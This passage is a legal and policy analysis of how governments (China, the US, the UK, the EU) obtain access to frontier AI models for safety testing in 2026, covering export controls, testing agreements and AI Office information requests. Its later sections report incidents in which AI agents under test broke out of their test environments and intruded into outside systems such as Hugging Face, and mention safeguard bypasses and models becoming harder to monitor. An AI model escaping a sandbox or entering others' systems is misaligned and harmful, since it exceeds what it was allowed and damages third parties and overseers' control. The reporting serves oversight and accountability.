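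Prompting is enough for tests of this kind, but Article 19 of the Measures gives inspectors more access. A company must cooperate and explain the source, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithms work. It must also provide the "necessary" technical and data support. The article does not specify whether that includes the model's weights. A Chinese company would find it hard to insist on a narrow reading, because it needs the same authorities to approve its next product.

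The Measures set no fines of their own but refer to the penalties in other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If none of those laws covers a violation, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. For a company whose customers are mostly Chinese, suspension is a far greater threat than South Korea's $20,000 fine.

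The CAC handles filings and inspections. China's counterpart to the foreign AI institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It brings together existing universities and research bodies and represents Chinese researchers internationally, but it has no known power to make a company give access to its model. A foreign institute that works with the association is therefore not dealing with the officials who inspect Chinese chatbots.

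### Chinese limits on helping foreign authorities

Inspectors who learn trade secrets or personal information under the Measures must keep them confidential and may not unlawfully give them to others. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, organisations in China need the Chinese authorities' approval to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which is broad enough to include weights, source code and test results. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal information.

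A company that breaks Article 36 faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the maximum rises to 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the authorities can also revoke the company's business licence. The EU could fine a large Chinese developer far more for refusing access, but the developer would probably still obey Beijing because it could survive a fine more easily than the loss of its licence.

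Article 36 might apply differently to the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. Because the AI Office is a regulator, a Chinese company would have good reason to regard it as a law enforcement body and ask for approval before answering. If the same company voluntarily let the British institute test a model, it could argue that Article 36 does not apply. In that case, the AI Office's legal power would make access harder for it to get.

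The difference may be small in practice, because China also restricts sending "important data" abroad and exporting certain technologies, and officials have broad discretion over what the rules cover. A cautious company would consult its government before cooperating with either body.

Publishing a model's weights avoids much of this difficulty. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have let anyone download the weights of many of their models. A foreign tester can run these models on its own computers, retrain them and study their internals without asking the developer for data stored in China. But it still cannot see the training data, internal test results or unreleased models.

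### A developer that refuses to open its weights

Suppose an American company with annual sales of $10 billion has two million users in South Korea, many business customers in Japan and none in China. It trained its newest model with 3 × 10^26 computing operations and stores the weights in Texas. The model refuses requests to attack power grids, and officials in all three countries want to retrain it to find out whether it is able to. They ask for the weights, and the company refuses to provide them.

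In South Korea, the company must have a local representative because it has more than a million users there. If the model also meets the other two conditions in Article 32, the company must send the minister the results of its own safety work. After that, withholding the weights may not breach any duty. If the ministry still ordered the company to hand them over and fined it for disobeying, the fine would be about $20,000, roughly the company's revenue per minute.

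Japan's government could remind the company of its duty to cooperate, give it formal advice and perhaps announce that it had refused. Some Japanese customers might then ask the company difficult questions or choose another supplier. The company might offer a limited test through an API to reassure them. This test would be useful but would not let officials retrain the model.

China's authorities could not act against this company under the 2023 Measures, because it offers no service there. If people in China still reached its chatbot abroad, Article 20 would let the CAC have other organisations block it. Blocking would protect Chinese users but would not show officials what the model can do. To enter the Chinese market, the company would first need to pass the CAC's tests, and the CAC could make deeper access a condition of entry. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland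 China, so neither would lose much by refusing such access.

The result would be different for a Chinese company that sells its chatbot in China. The CAC could require testing before launch and suspend the service if the company stopped cooperating. South Korea and Japan have no comparable power, even over their own developers. A Korean model trained with less than 10^26 operations falls outside the safety duties in Article 32, and a Japanese developer can refuse a test just as an American one can.

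## How US security measures shut out foreign testers in 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed a licence from the US Commerce Department before it could let any foreign tester use its two newest models. In September, according to press reports, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep other new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The evidence for the June episode is much stronger, because Bloomberg published the order, while most of what outsiders know about the September request comes from anonymous officials.

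### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safety restrictions and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. The two models have similar technical foundations, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

Three days later, at 5.21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it a licence requirement. Anthropic needed a licence to export the models, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer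 them within a foreign country.

Under a licence requirement, the Commerce Department can license one recipient, such as an allied country's AI institute, and refuse others. But Anthropic had only about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), which is hardly enough time to apply for a licence.

Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa would therefore have needed a licence to use a model she had helped build. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

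The directive made no exception for allied governments. The UK institute had already tested both models, as a minister answering for the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology told the House of Lords on 16 June. The ban therefore came too late to prevent pre-release testing, but it would have stopped the institute from checking any changes Anthropic later made to the safeguards.

### How export control applies to a model

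Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular export. This is quick because BIS does not have to publish a rule or consult anyone. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic directive and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

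The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds for a licence requirement covering every foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

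It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. US law treats some disclosures inside the country as exports. If a company in Texas shows controlled source code to an Indian citizen on a temporary visa, this counts as a "deemed export" to India. But the rule applies only if the company releases the technology itself, and someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives an answer, not the weights or the source code.

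The government's earlier guidance supports this distinction. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let BIS regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks this power now.

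The Commerce Department could reply that a model is different because a rival can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on deemed exports still exclude that version. This argument works well for ordinary customers, who ask far too few questions to copy a model's abilities.

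Testers often want more than a model's answers, and Harvard Law Review accepts that access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology under US export law. The US government therefore has its weakest legal case against a foreign institute that only sends prompts, and its strongest against one that wants to fine-tune the model or study its internals. The European Commission's implementing regulation lets the Commission demand weights and source code, which US export law covers most clearly.

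Tests through an API could also fall under export control because of what the model produces. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single answer might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. Few customers would ever receive such an answer, but an institute is trying to obtain one when it tests whether a model can help build a chemical weapon.

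The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and according to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exemption. The exemption would not apply to pre-release testing, because a model that nobody outside the company has used is not widely available.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to rule on the question. The next developer to receive such a directive may therefore be as unsure as Anthropic was whether it is lawful.

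### Why the government acted

The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and said the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave a less flattering account, claiming that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the problem and refused to fix it, according to the news site Semafor. A person close to the White House told Semafor that the warning had come from Amazon. Another source said that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not identify the group or establish how it had got in.

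These accounts may describe two separate worries. A way around the safeguards would explain the controls on Fable 5, which the public could use, but it is a weaker explanation for those on Mythos 5, which only trusted partners had. If officials believed that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos 5, they had a reason to restrict that model too, and to rely on a rule about military intelligence. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. Sacks denied this.

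The directive covered the British institute because it covered all foreigners, and none of the explanations gives a reason to exclude the institute in particular. The institute had already had access to both models, and nobody has publicly accused it of leaking them.

### The controls are lifted

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, but the directive took it away within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit that month, but the meeting was inconclusive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Chatham House also reports an attempt at the summit to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models.

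In the House of Lords, a peer asked whether ministers had sought an assurance that the US government would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the flaw. The minister replied that the British government was in touch with the Americans, but it was not for her to discuss their export decisions. Another peer said that the UK institute had found ways around the safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. He wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay or prevent launches. Such a power could not have made the US government let British testers use Fable 5, although it could have kept the model off the British market.

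The US government first eased the controls on 26 June. A second letter from Lutnick, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to a source quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), and Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations. The British government's testers therefore could not use Mythos 5, although British citizens employed by a listed organisation could use it at work.

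Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The second letter did not ease the controls on Fable 5, but he withdrew all of them on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios. ITPro reports that the company also tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access. Chatham House notes that Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which international partners would receive Mythos. The company no longer needed a licence, but it had a recent reason to ask Washington before giving Mythos to anyone abroad.

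In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without receiving an export order. Only a small group of partners got access, and OpenAI had shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo described in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The company still complied, less than two weeks after Anthropic had faced the consequences of falling out with the administration.

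### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the UK institute access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. In its launch post, quoted by Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the company said that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad.

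The institute gave a similar account in a letter published later that month. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the institute as saying that Anthropic had made clear at release that "no organisations outside of the US had access". The institute added that it was talking daily with Anthropic and other companies, and that its long-standing testing arrangements continued.

The letter shows that Anthropic had not singled out Britain, but it does not show who set the limit or why. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that a request from Washington caused the refusal, but it gives no source, and the other reports do not confirm the claim.

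The suspicion is still reasonable, because Anthropic was coordinating access to Mythos with the US government, which had cut off foreign users of the previous version less than three months earlier. But the company could have limited the launch on its own to avoid another order. In that case, the June directive would have influenced the decision even if no official mentioned the British institute.

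Other evidence suggests that the US government was not keeping every new model from British testers then. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its public release that week. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* concluded that withholding one model might be a single decision rather than a policy, and that the next launch would show which it was.

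### The request to test in the United States first

The next launches came three weeks later, on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported two days later that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. Kelly, who summarises the report, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

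A senior US official defended the request, telling Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Although anonymous, the statement is much better evidence of government involvement than anyone has produced for Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg's own sources also described the request, but said the companies were to withhold the models until the US authorities had judged them secure. That would be a stricter condition, because a model can complete its tests and still fail them.

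The official's words could also cover Mythos 5.1, since it was a new frontier model. But if the policy applied to every model, American officials must have either finished with Astra before the British institute received it or made an exception. The official may also have been describing an informal habit as a settled policy, and no published document sets out such a policy.

The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Once Opus 5.5 was on sale, the institute could presumably use it like any other customer, but it could not get a version without safeguards that way or recover the weeks it had lost before launch.

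### Access returns in October

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. According to The Straits Times' summary of that report, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could now give the institute early access without upsetting the administration.

Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. He said ministers had worked "to retain access" in talks with the US government and the developers, including at a gathering the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly.

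Narayan named only one of the models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The September reports concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing a Google model does not prove that the institute had regained access to those companies' models. His wider statement suggests that it had, but does not establish whether it ever received Mythos 5.1. No new restriction on the institute appears to have been reported after that, as of December 2026.

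The institute regained access because ministers lobbied for it. Britain is a close ally with a well-regarded institute, and it could raise the matter with both the White House and the heads of the companies. Most countries that want to test American models have much less to offer in such talks.

### The American case and the allies' objections

The US government has a reasonable case for testing first. A model that can find unknown security flaws is useful to hostile intelligence services, and each additional organisation that holds a version without safeguards is another place where someone could steal or misuse it. Testing in one country first limits how many people have the model while its dangers are still unknown. American agencies also have secret information about foreign hackers that other testers lack.

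In the UK institute's July tests, AI agents acted against real people and organisations. American officials could also cite this as a reason to examine models without safeguards before they are sent abroad.

These arguments support letting American testers go first, provided that foreign testers still get a turn before launch. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 5 April. If the US government takes the full 30 days allowed by the June executive order, it finishes on 31 March, and the British institute has five days left. If the developer launches as soon as the American review ends, the institute has no time to test. Testing in both countries at once would avoid the delay, and the institute has handled unreleased models for years.

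CAISI may also be less able to do the work than the institute it displaces, because its budget is much smaller. The NSA and other agencies can help with hacking tests, but a second team with different methods will often find flaws that the first team missed. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis caused by AI and weakens the evidence and trust needed to deal with one. This seems right for models that are about to go on sale worldwide, because hackers in any country will soon be able to use them against American companies as well as British ones.

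RUSI mainly objects to the secrecy of the process. A classified threshold determines which models the US government sees first, so a foreign government can't tell whether a model qualifies or argue that the officials chose badly. RUSI contrasts this with the AI Act, which sets out the AI Office's powers publicly. RUSI accepts that governments may have good reasons to demand access, but wants the criteria to be public and those left out to be able to appeal.

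Some allies are trying to depend less on American models. RUSI mentions a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, that plans to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and a European Commission package to promote European AI tools and infrastructure. The package was not a reply to the June directive, because such packages take many months to prepare, but the directive gave its supporters a good example of the risk of this dependence. Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that frequent bans would leave British companies that build on American models a step behind. Domestic models would also give the British institute something to test that Washington could not withhold, though it would still need access to the American models that attackers use.

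According to The Next Web, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded from the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Mandatory testing would have helped against a request from the White House but not against the June directive.

### When an EU access decision meets an export ban

In June the European Commission could not yet order any developer to give access to a model, so Anthropic had only the American order to obey. Since August, the Commission and the US government have been able to give a developer contradictory orders.

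Suppose an American company sells a model in the EU. The Commission adopts a decision under Article 92 requiring the company to provide the weights within 30 days, so that testers can fine-tune the model and measure its hacking ability. A week later, the company receives an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before it gives the model to any foreign person. The letter also covers transfers within a foreign country, so the company would still need a licence to hand over a copy kept on a server in Dublin.

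The company should first apply for a licence and ask the Commission for more time. Lutnick's letter of 26 June shows that the Commerce Department can exempt named organisations from a general ban, so it could also exempt the AI Office. The department might agree to tests through an API but not to a transfer of the weights. The Commission would then have to decide whether API access was enough for its purposes. It would be enough for some tests but not for fine-tuning.

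The company could also propose that Americans do the testing. The Commission may appoint independent experts, and the appointment rules do not appear to restrict it to Europeans. If the experts were US citizens working on the company's servers in California, giving them the model would not normally be an export. The Commerce Department might object that they were acting for a foreign authority, and it might also want to control their report. A statement that the model completed an attack in 3 of 10 attempts should cause little trouble, but the attack code could count as controlled technology. The Commission would get less detail than it wanted, but far more than if nobody ran the test.

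The company could ask the EU's courts to annul the access decision and to suspend it in the meantime, because a legal challenge does not automatically suspend a decision. In a US court, it could argue, as Legion LegalTech did, that the export order was unlawful. That argument would be strongest if the Commission wanted API access and weakest if it wanted the weights.

If none of this worked, the company would almost certainly obey the US government. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Commission can impose much larger fines on the company but cannot imprison anyone.

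The force of the Commission's other threat, the loss of the European market, would depend on the type of ban. A ban like the one in June stops sales to Europeans as well as testing, so the company would have no European sales of that model to lose. If the US government allowed sales in Europe but forbade the company to give the weights to European officials, the threat would be real. The Commission could argue that Europeans should not have to use a model that their authorities are not allowed to examine. The US government would then have to choose between relaxing the ban and letting an American company lose European customers.

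### Whether a fine would stand

Article 101 has no exception for companies whose home government forbids them to comply. Read literally, it would let the Commission fine the company in the example for deliberately withholding the weights.

The EU's courts would probably look at whether the company had any choice. In competition law, they excuse conduct when the law left a company no room to act differently, although the leading cases concern the laws of EU member states. The Court of Justice considered American law in the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, in which foreign producers had fixed the prices of wood pulp sold in Europe. Some American producers argued that the European authorities should not interfere because US law exempted their export association from American cartel rules. The court rejected this argument because US law permitted the association but did not require anyone to join it.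 Because the companies could have obeyed both legal systems, the court did not have to decide what would happen if they could not.

Of the two American measures of 2026, the June directive was an order and the September one was a request. A company that withheld a model because of such an order could claim a true conflict between American law and the Commission's demands. A company that withheld one because of such a request could not, since no American law would have stopped it from obeying the Commission. A fine would very probably stand in the second case, even if the company feared what the White House might do next.

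In the first case, much would depend on the company's efforts. The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in 1958, when Swiss secrecy law prevented a Swiss company from handing over its bank's records. The court held that the company should not lose its whole case, because it was unable to comply and had tried in good faith to get permission. The ruling does not bind European judges, but they could easily reason the same way. A developer that never applied for a licence would look negligent at the least, but one that had applied promptly, been refused and offered the Commission every lawful alternative would have a good chance of getting a fine annulled or reduced to a token amount.

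The company would also have to prove that the order existed. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and outsiders could read the one to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it. A developer might need the Commerce Department's agreement before showing such a letter to officials in Brussels. If an official had made the demand by telephone, the company might have no document to show them.

The Commission might never impose a fine. The June controls lasted 18 days, and the Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings. If a future ban were as short, the provider could give access once the ban ended, and the Commission would have little reason to punish the delay. The Commission would still have lost those weeks of testing, which would matter most if the model was already in use.

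## What the EU obtained in 2026, by negotiation and by formal request

By December 2026, the EU had negotiated access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 for one of its agencies. Through formal requests under the AI Act, the AI Office had also obtained written answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. As far as outsiders know, the EU had not ordered any developer to give it access to a model.

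### OpenAI's offer

When OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May, nobody had decided which European officials would use it. According to The Decoder, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier named three candidates: the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and DG Connect, the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

ENISA and the AI Office would want such a model for different reasons. ENISA helps member states defend their networks, so it could use a model with strong hacking skills to find flaws in European software before criminals do. The AI Office supervises developers, so it would want to know how dangerous the model is and whether OpenAI has dealt with the danger.

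OpenAI described its offer mainly as help for defenders. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's "OpenAI for Countries" programme, wrote to the Commission and the member states about giving trusted users "defensive tools", according to KFGO. Defenders can do a lot with the version of a model that other trusted customers get, but evaluators often need one without safeguards.

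Mint reported in early June that the EU had already secured access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. In mid-May the Commission had confirmed only an offer and further talks, so Mint may have mistaken the offer for access. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA had received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, by 10 September.

### Five months of talks over Mythos

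The talks with Anthropic took longer. In May, a journalist asked Regnier whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, and he avoided the question. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA access, after the EU lobbied for it. On 2 June the Commission publicly welcomed "potential future access", which is probably why Chatham House dates the offer to early June.

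By then Anthropic had reportedly told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share the model. Mint adds that EU officials had spent the previous week discussing this with the US administration.

The timing is odd, because the US directive restricting Anthropic's exports came only on 12 June. No publicly known order required a licence in late May, and the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos in April. Either American officials had approved the British tests but not yet the European ones, or Anthropic had decided it would be unwise to go ahead without asking. Either way, the US government could delay the EU's access before it had issued any order.

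The directive then made permission a legal requirement for 18 days. Bloomberg describes foreign institutions' access to Mythos as still "in limbo" after it was lifted. On 14 July, two weeks after the controls ended, ENISA still had no model, and a committee of the European Parliament questioned Donny Greenberg of Anthropic's technical staff. According to White, who covered the hearing for the privacy association IAPP, the committee asked about American control over access to advanced models, among other subjects.

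American policy caused only part of the delay. Bloomberg also reports that the two sides argued for months over the type and scope of ENISA's access. Neither has said publicly what they disagreed about, and the final terms are unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether ENISA received a version without safeguards or how long the agency may keep it.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Bloomberg and Euronews both put the wait at about three months, but Bloomberg counted from Anthropic's proposal in late May, while Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counted from the model's release to selected partners in June. The wait was five months if counted from 7 April, when Anthropic announced the first Mythos model.

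The Commission also confirmed that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier. ENISA could still learn a good deal from Mythos 5 about the attacks that European networks would soon face. But it could not check whether the newer model was better at carrying out those attacks, or whether Anthropic had changed the safeguards.

### ENISA instead of the AI Office

ENISA has no power over model developers under the AI Act, so it cannot fine Anthropic or ask it to improve its safeguards. ENISA's tests count towards an evaluation under Article 92 only if the Commission formally makes them part of one. The Commission needs such an evaluation before it can request better safeguards against a systemic risk.

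Suppose ENISA discovers that Mythos 5 can take over the control software of European water-treatment plants. It can warn the plants' operators and the software's manufacturer, which may be the most urgent step. If its agreement with Anthropic allows, it can also tell the AI Office, which could start its own investigation based on the warning. The office would then have to consult the AI Board and adopt an access decision, even though ENISA already had the model.

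Anthropic may have preferred ENISA because a cybersecurity agency can't use what it learns to fine the company. There is no public evidence of its motives, and ENISA was an obvious choice for a model known for finding security flaws. But if the risk of fines was part of the reason, the AI Office's legal powers made it harder for the office to get the model by agreement.

### Whether the August powers helped

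ENISA's access became public 39 days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Those powers may have helped a little, because a company that expects a regulator to supervise it for years has a reason to settle an argument with the regulator's colleagues. This pressure could have worked before August too, since every developer knew the date in advance. In May, Regnier said that OpenAI's offer showed the EU had been right to pass its laws.

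The details of the deal suggest that the effect was small. Anthropic had already proposed ENISA as the recipient in May, and it still withheld its newest model in September. OpenAI had made its offer months before anyone could fine it. The UK, which had no statutory access power, had received Mythos far earlier. The end of the American export controls better explains why a deal became possible, though the remaining disagreement over scope delayed it for another ten weeks.

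It is also uncertain whether the Commission could legally have ordered access to Mythos. The Act covers models on the EU market, and Anthropic said at launch that only US organisations had Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 had gone only to selected partners, and it is unclear whether any were European customers.

The Commission had a much stronger case for access to Fable 5, which Anthropic had been selling worldwide since 1 July and which has similar technical foundations to Mythos 5. The AI Office could have used an access decision to request the weights, then tried to remove the extra safety restrictions itself. Testing the resulting model might have come close to testing Mythos 5. There is no sign that the Commission tried this.

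### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its power to demand documents within a month of getting it, almost certainly on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives that date. Its author, Mätzler, is well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, as saying that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, three days after the press had reported the requests.

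The office sent two sets of questions. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The other, about safety, went to an unknown number of developers of the most advanced models. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) instead gives "more than 30" as the total for both sets, and places the companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Either way, most of the letters seem to have been about copyright.

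Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions covered:

- how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

She added that the Commission had not sent letters to some developers because it had been in close contact with them for months. A company that received no letter may therefore have been unusually open with the Commission.

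The question about outside evaluators is useful because developers rarely publish the terms on which they let others test their models. The office might learn that one company gave testers three weeks with a version without safeguards, while another gave them four days with the public version. It could then judge how much weight to give each set of test results.

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The Commission can still fine a model provider that ignores one. Euractiv describes a gentler procedure, in which the Commission sends a second request if the company does not respond to the first, and can impose a fine if the company ignores that one too. A company that ignored the first letter would therefore probably get a second chance, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

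### Questions about agents that broke into outside systems

The summer's hacking incidents gave the office a more specific subject. OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a closed environment. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied the test machines with software packages, and used it to reach the internet. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

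Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Someone had set up the test environment wrongly and left it connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords and services that required no password.

Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the incidents. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The officials are better placed to know what the companies told the Commission, and Benifei, as a member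 of parliament, may not have known about the private briefings. But in November Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She was speaking about several companies, so they probably briefed the Commission about some incidents but not others.

The dates of the follow-up questions are harder to establish. On 9 October AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named the two companies as recipients of requests. The Commission had not named them before. Bloomberg's later reporting also says the Commission contacted both companies in October about the incidents. But in Lisbon on 9 November, Virkkunen told reporters that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents "last Friday", which was 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quotes her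 as saying that the companies had answered an earlier, more general request.

KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports two requests to each company. The simplest explanation is that the companies received general questions in August, which the press linked to them by name in October, and detailed questions on 6 November. The October contact may instead have been a separate letter, in which case KultureGeek's count is too low or leaves out the August round. Virkkunen's date for the detailed questions is the most reliable, because her own officials had sent them three days before she spoke.

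In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

According to KultureGeek, the replies arrived on 24 November, 18 days after the detailed questions. ENISA had waited about fifteen weeks for Mythos 5 after Anthropic proposed to share it. The comparison unfairly favours the formal requests, because writing a letter is much easier than arranging secure access to a model, and no American order stopped either company from answering. Still, the office got its answers without months of bargaining over what it could ask.

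### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission has no right to investigate these incidents because the agents got out during tests. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts therefore think the Act does not apply.

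A Commission official gave a different answer in October. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

This answer makes sense as policy. Lawmakers exempted testing because a model in a closed laboratory is unlikely to hurt anyone, and that reason no longer applies once the model gets out. The Act's wording supports the Commission less. OpenAI did not supply its model to Hugging Face, so the break-in hardly counts as placing it on the market. The exception for testing in real-world conditions doesn't fit well either, because the Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside one.

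The Commission has a better argument if it focuses on the company's precautions instead of the status of the escaped model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek cites Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risks of developing and selling them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell such models in the EU, so they already have this duty. They could reply that the exclusion covers all testing before release and overrides Article 55, but that reading would leave the duty to assess development risks with very little effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law pointless.

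The dispute may not matter for some incidents, because the exclusion covers only tests done before a model reaches the market. A company testing a model it already sold in Europe could not use the exclusion, so part of the case may depend on which models the companies say were involved.

Both companies have also signed the Code of Practice, in which they promise to reduce risks, report serious incidents and correct what went wrong. A voluntary code can't extend the Act to conduct that the Act excludes, but signing it makes it awkward for a company to claim that a serious incident doesn't concern the Commission.

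The outcome will affect access as well as fines. If the official is right, the AI Office could demand access to an unreleased model that had escaped and affected the EU market, although it normally cannot get access to a model before launch. A developer that noticed a minor escape might then be tempted to describe it as too small to report, because reporting it could lead officials to demand access to its newest model. If the official is wrong, a developer could refuse access to a model that had already attacked European companies, as long as the model was not yet on sale.

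### The planned investigations

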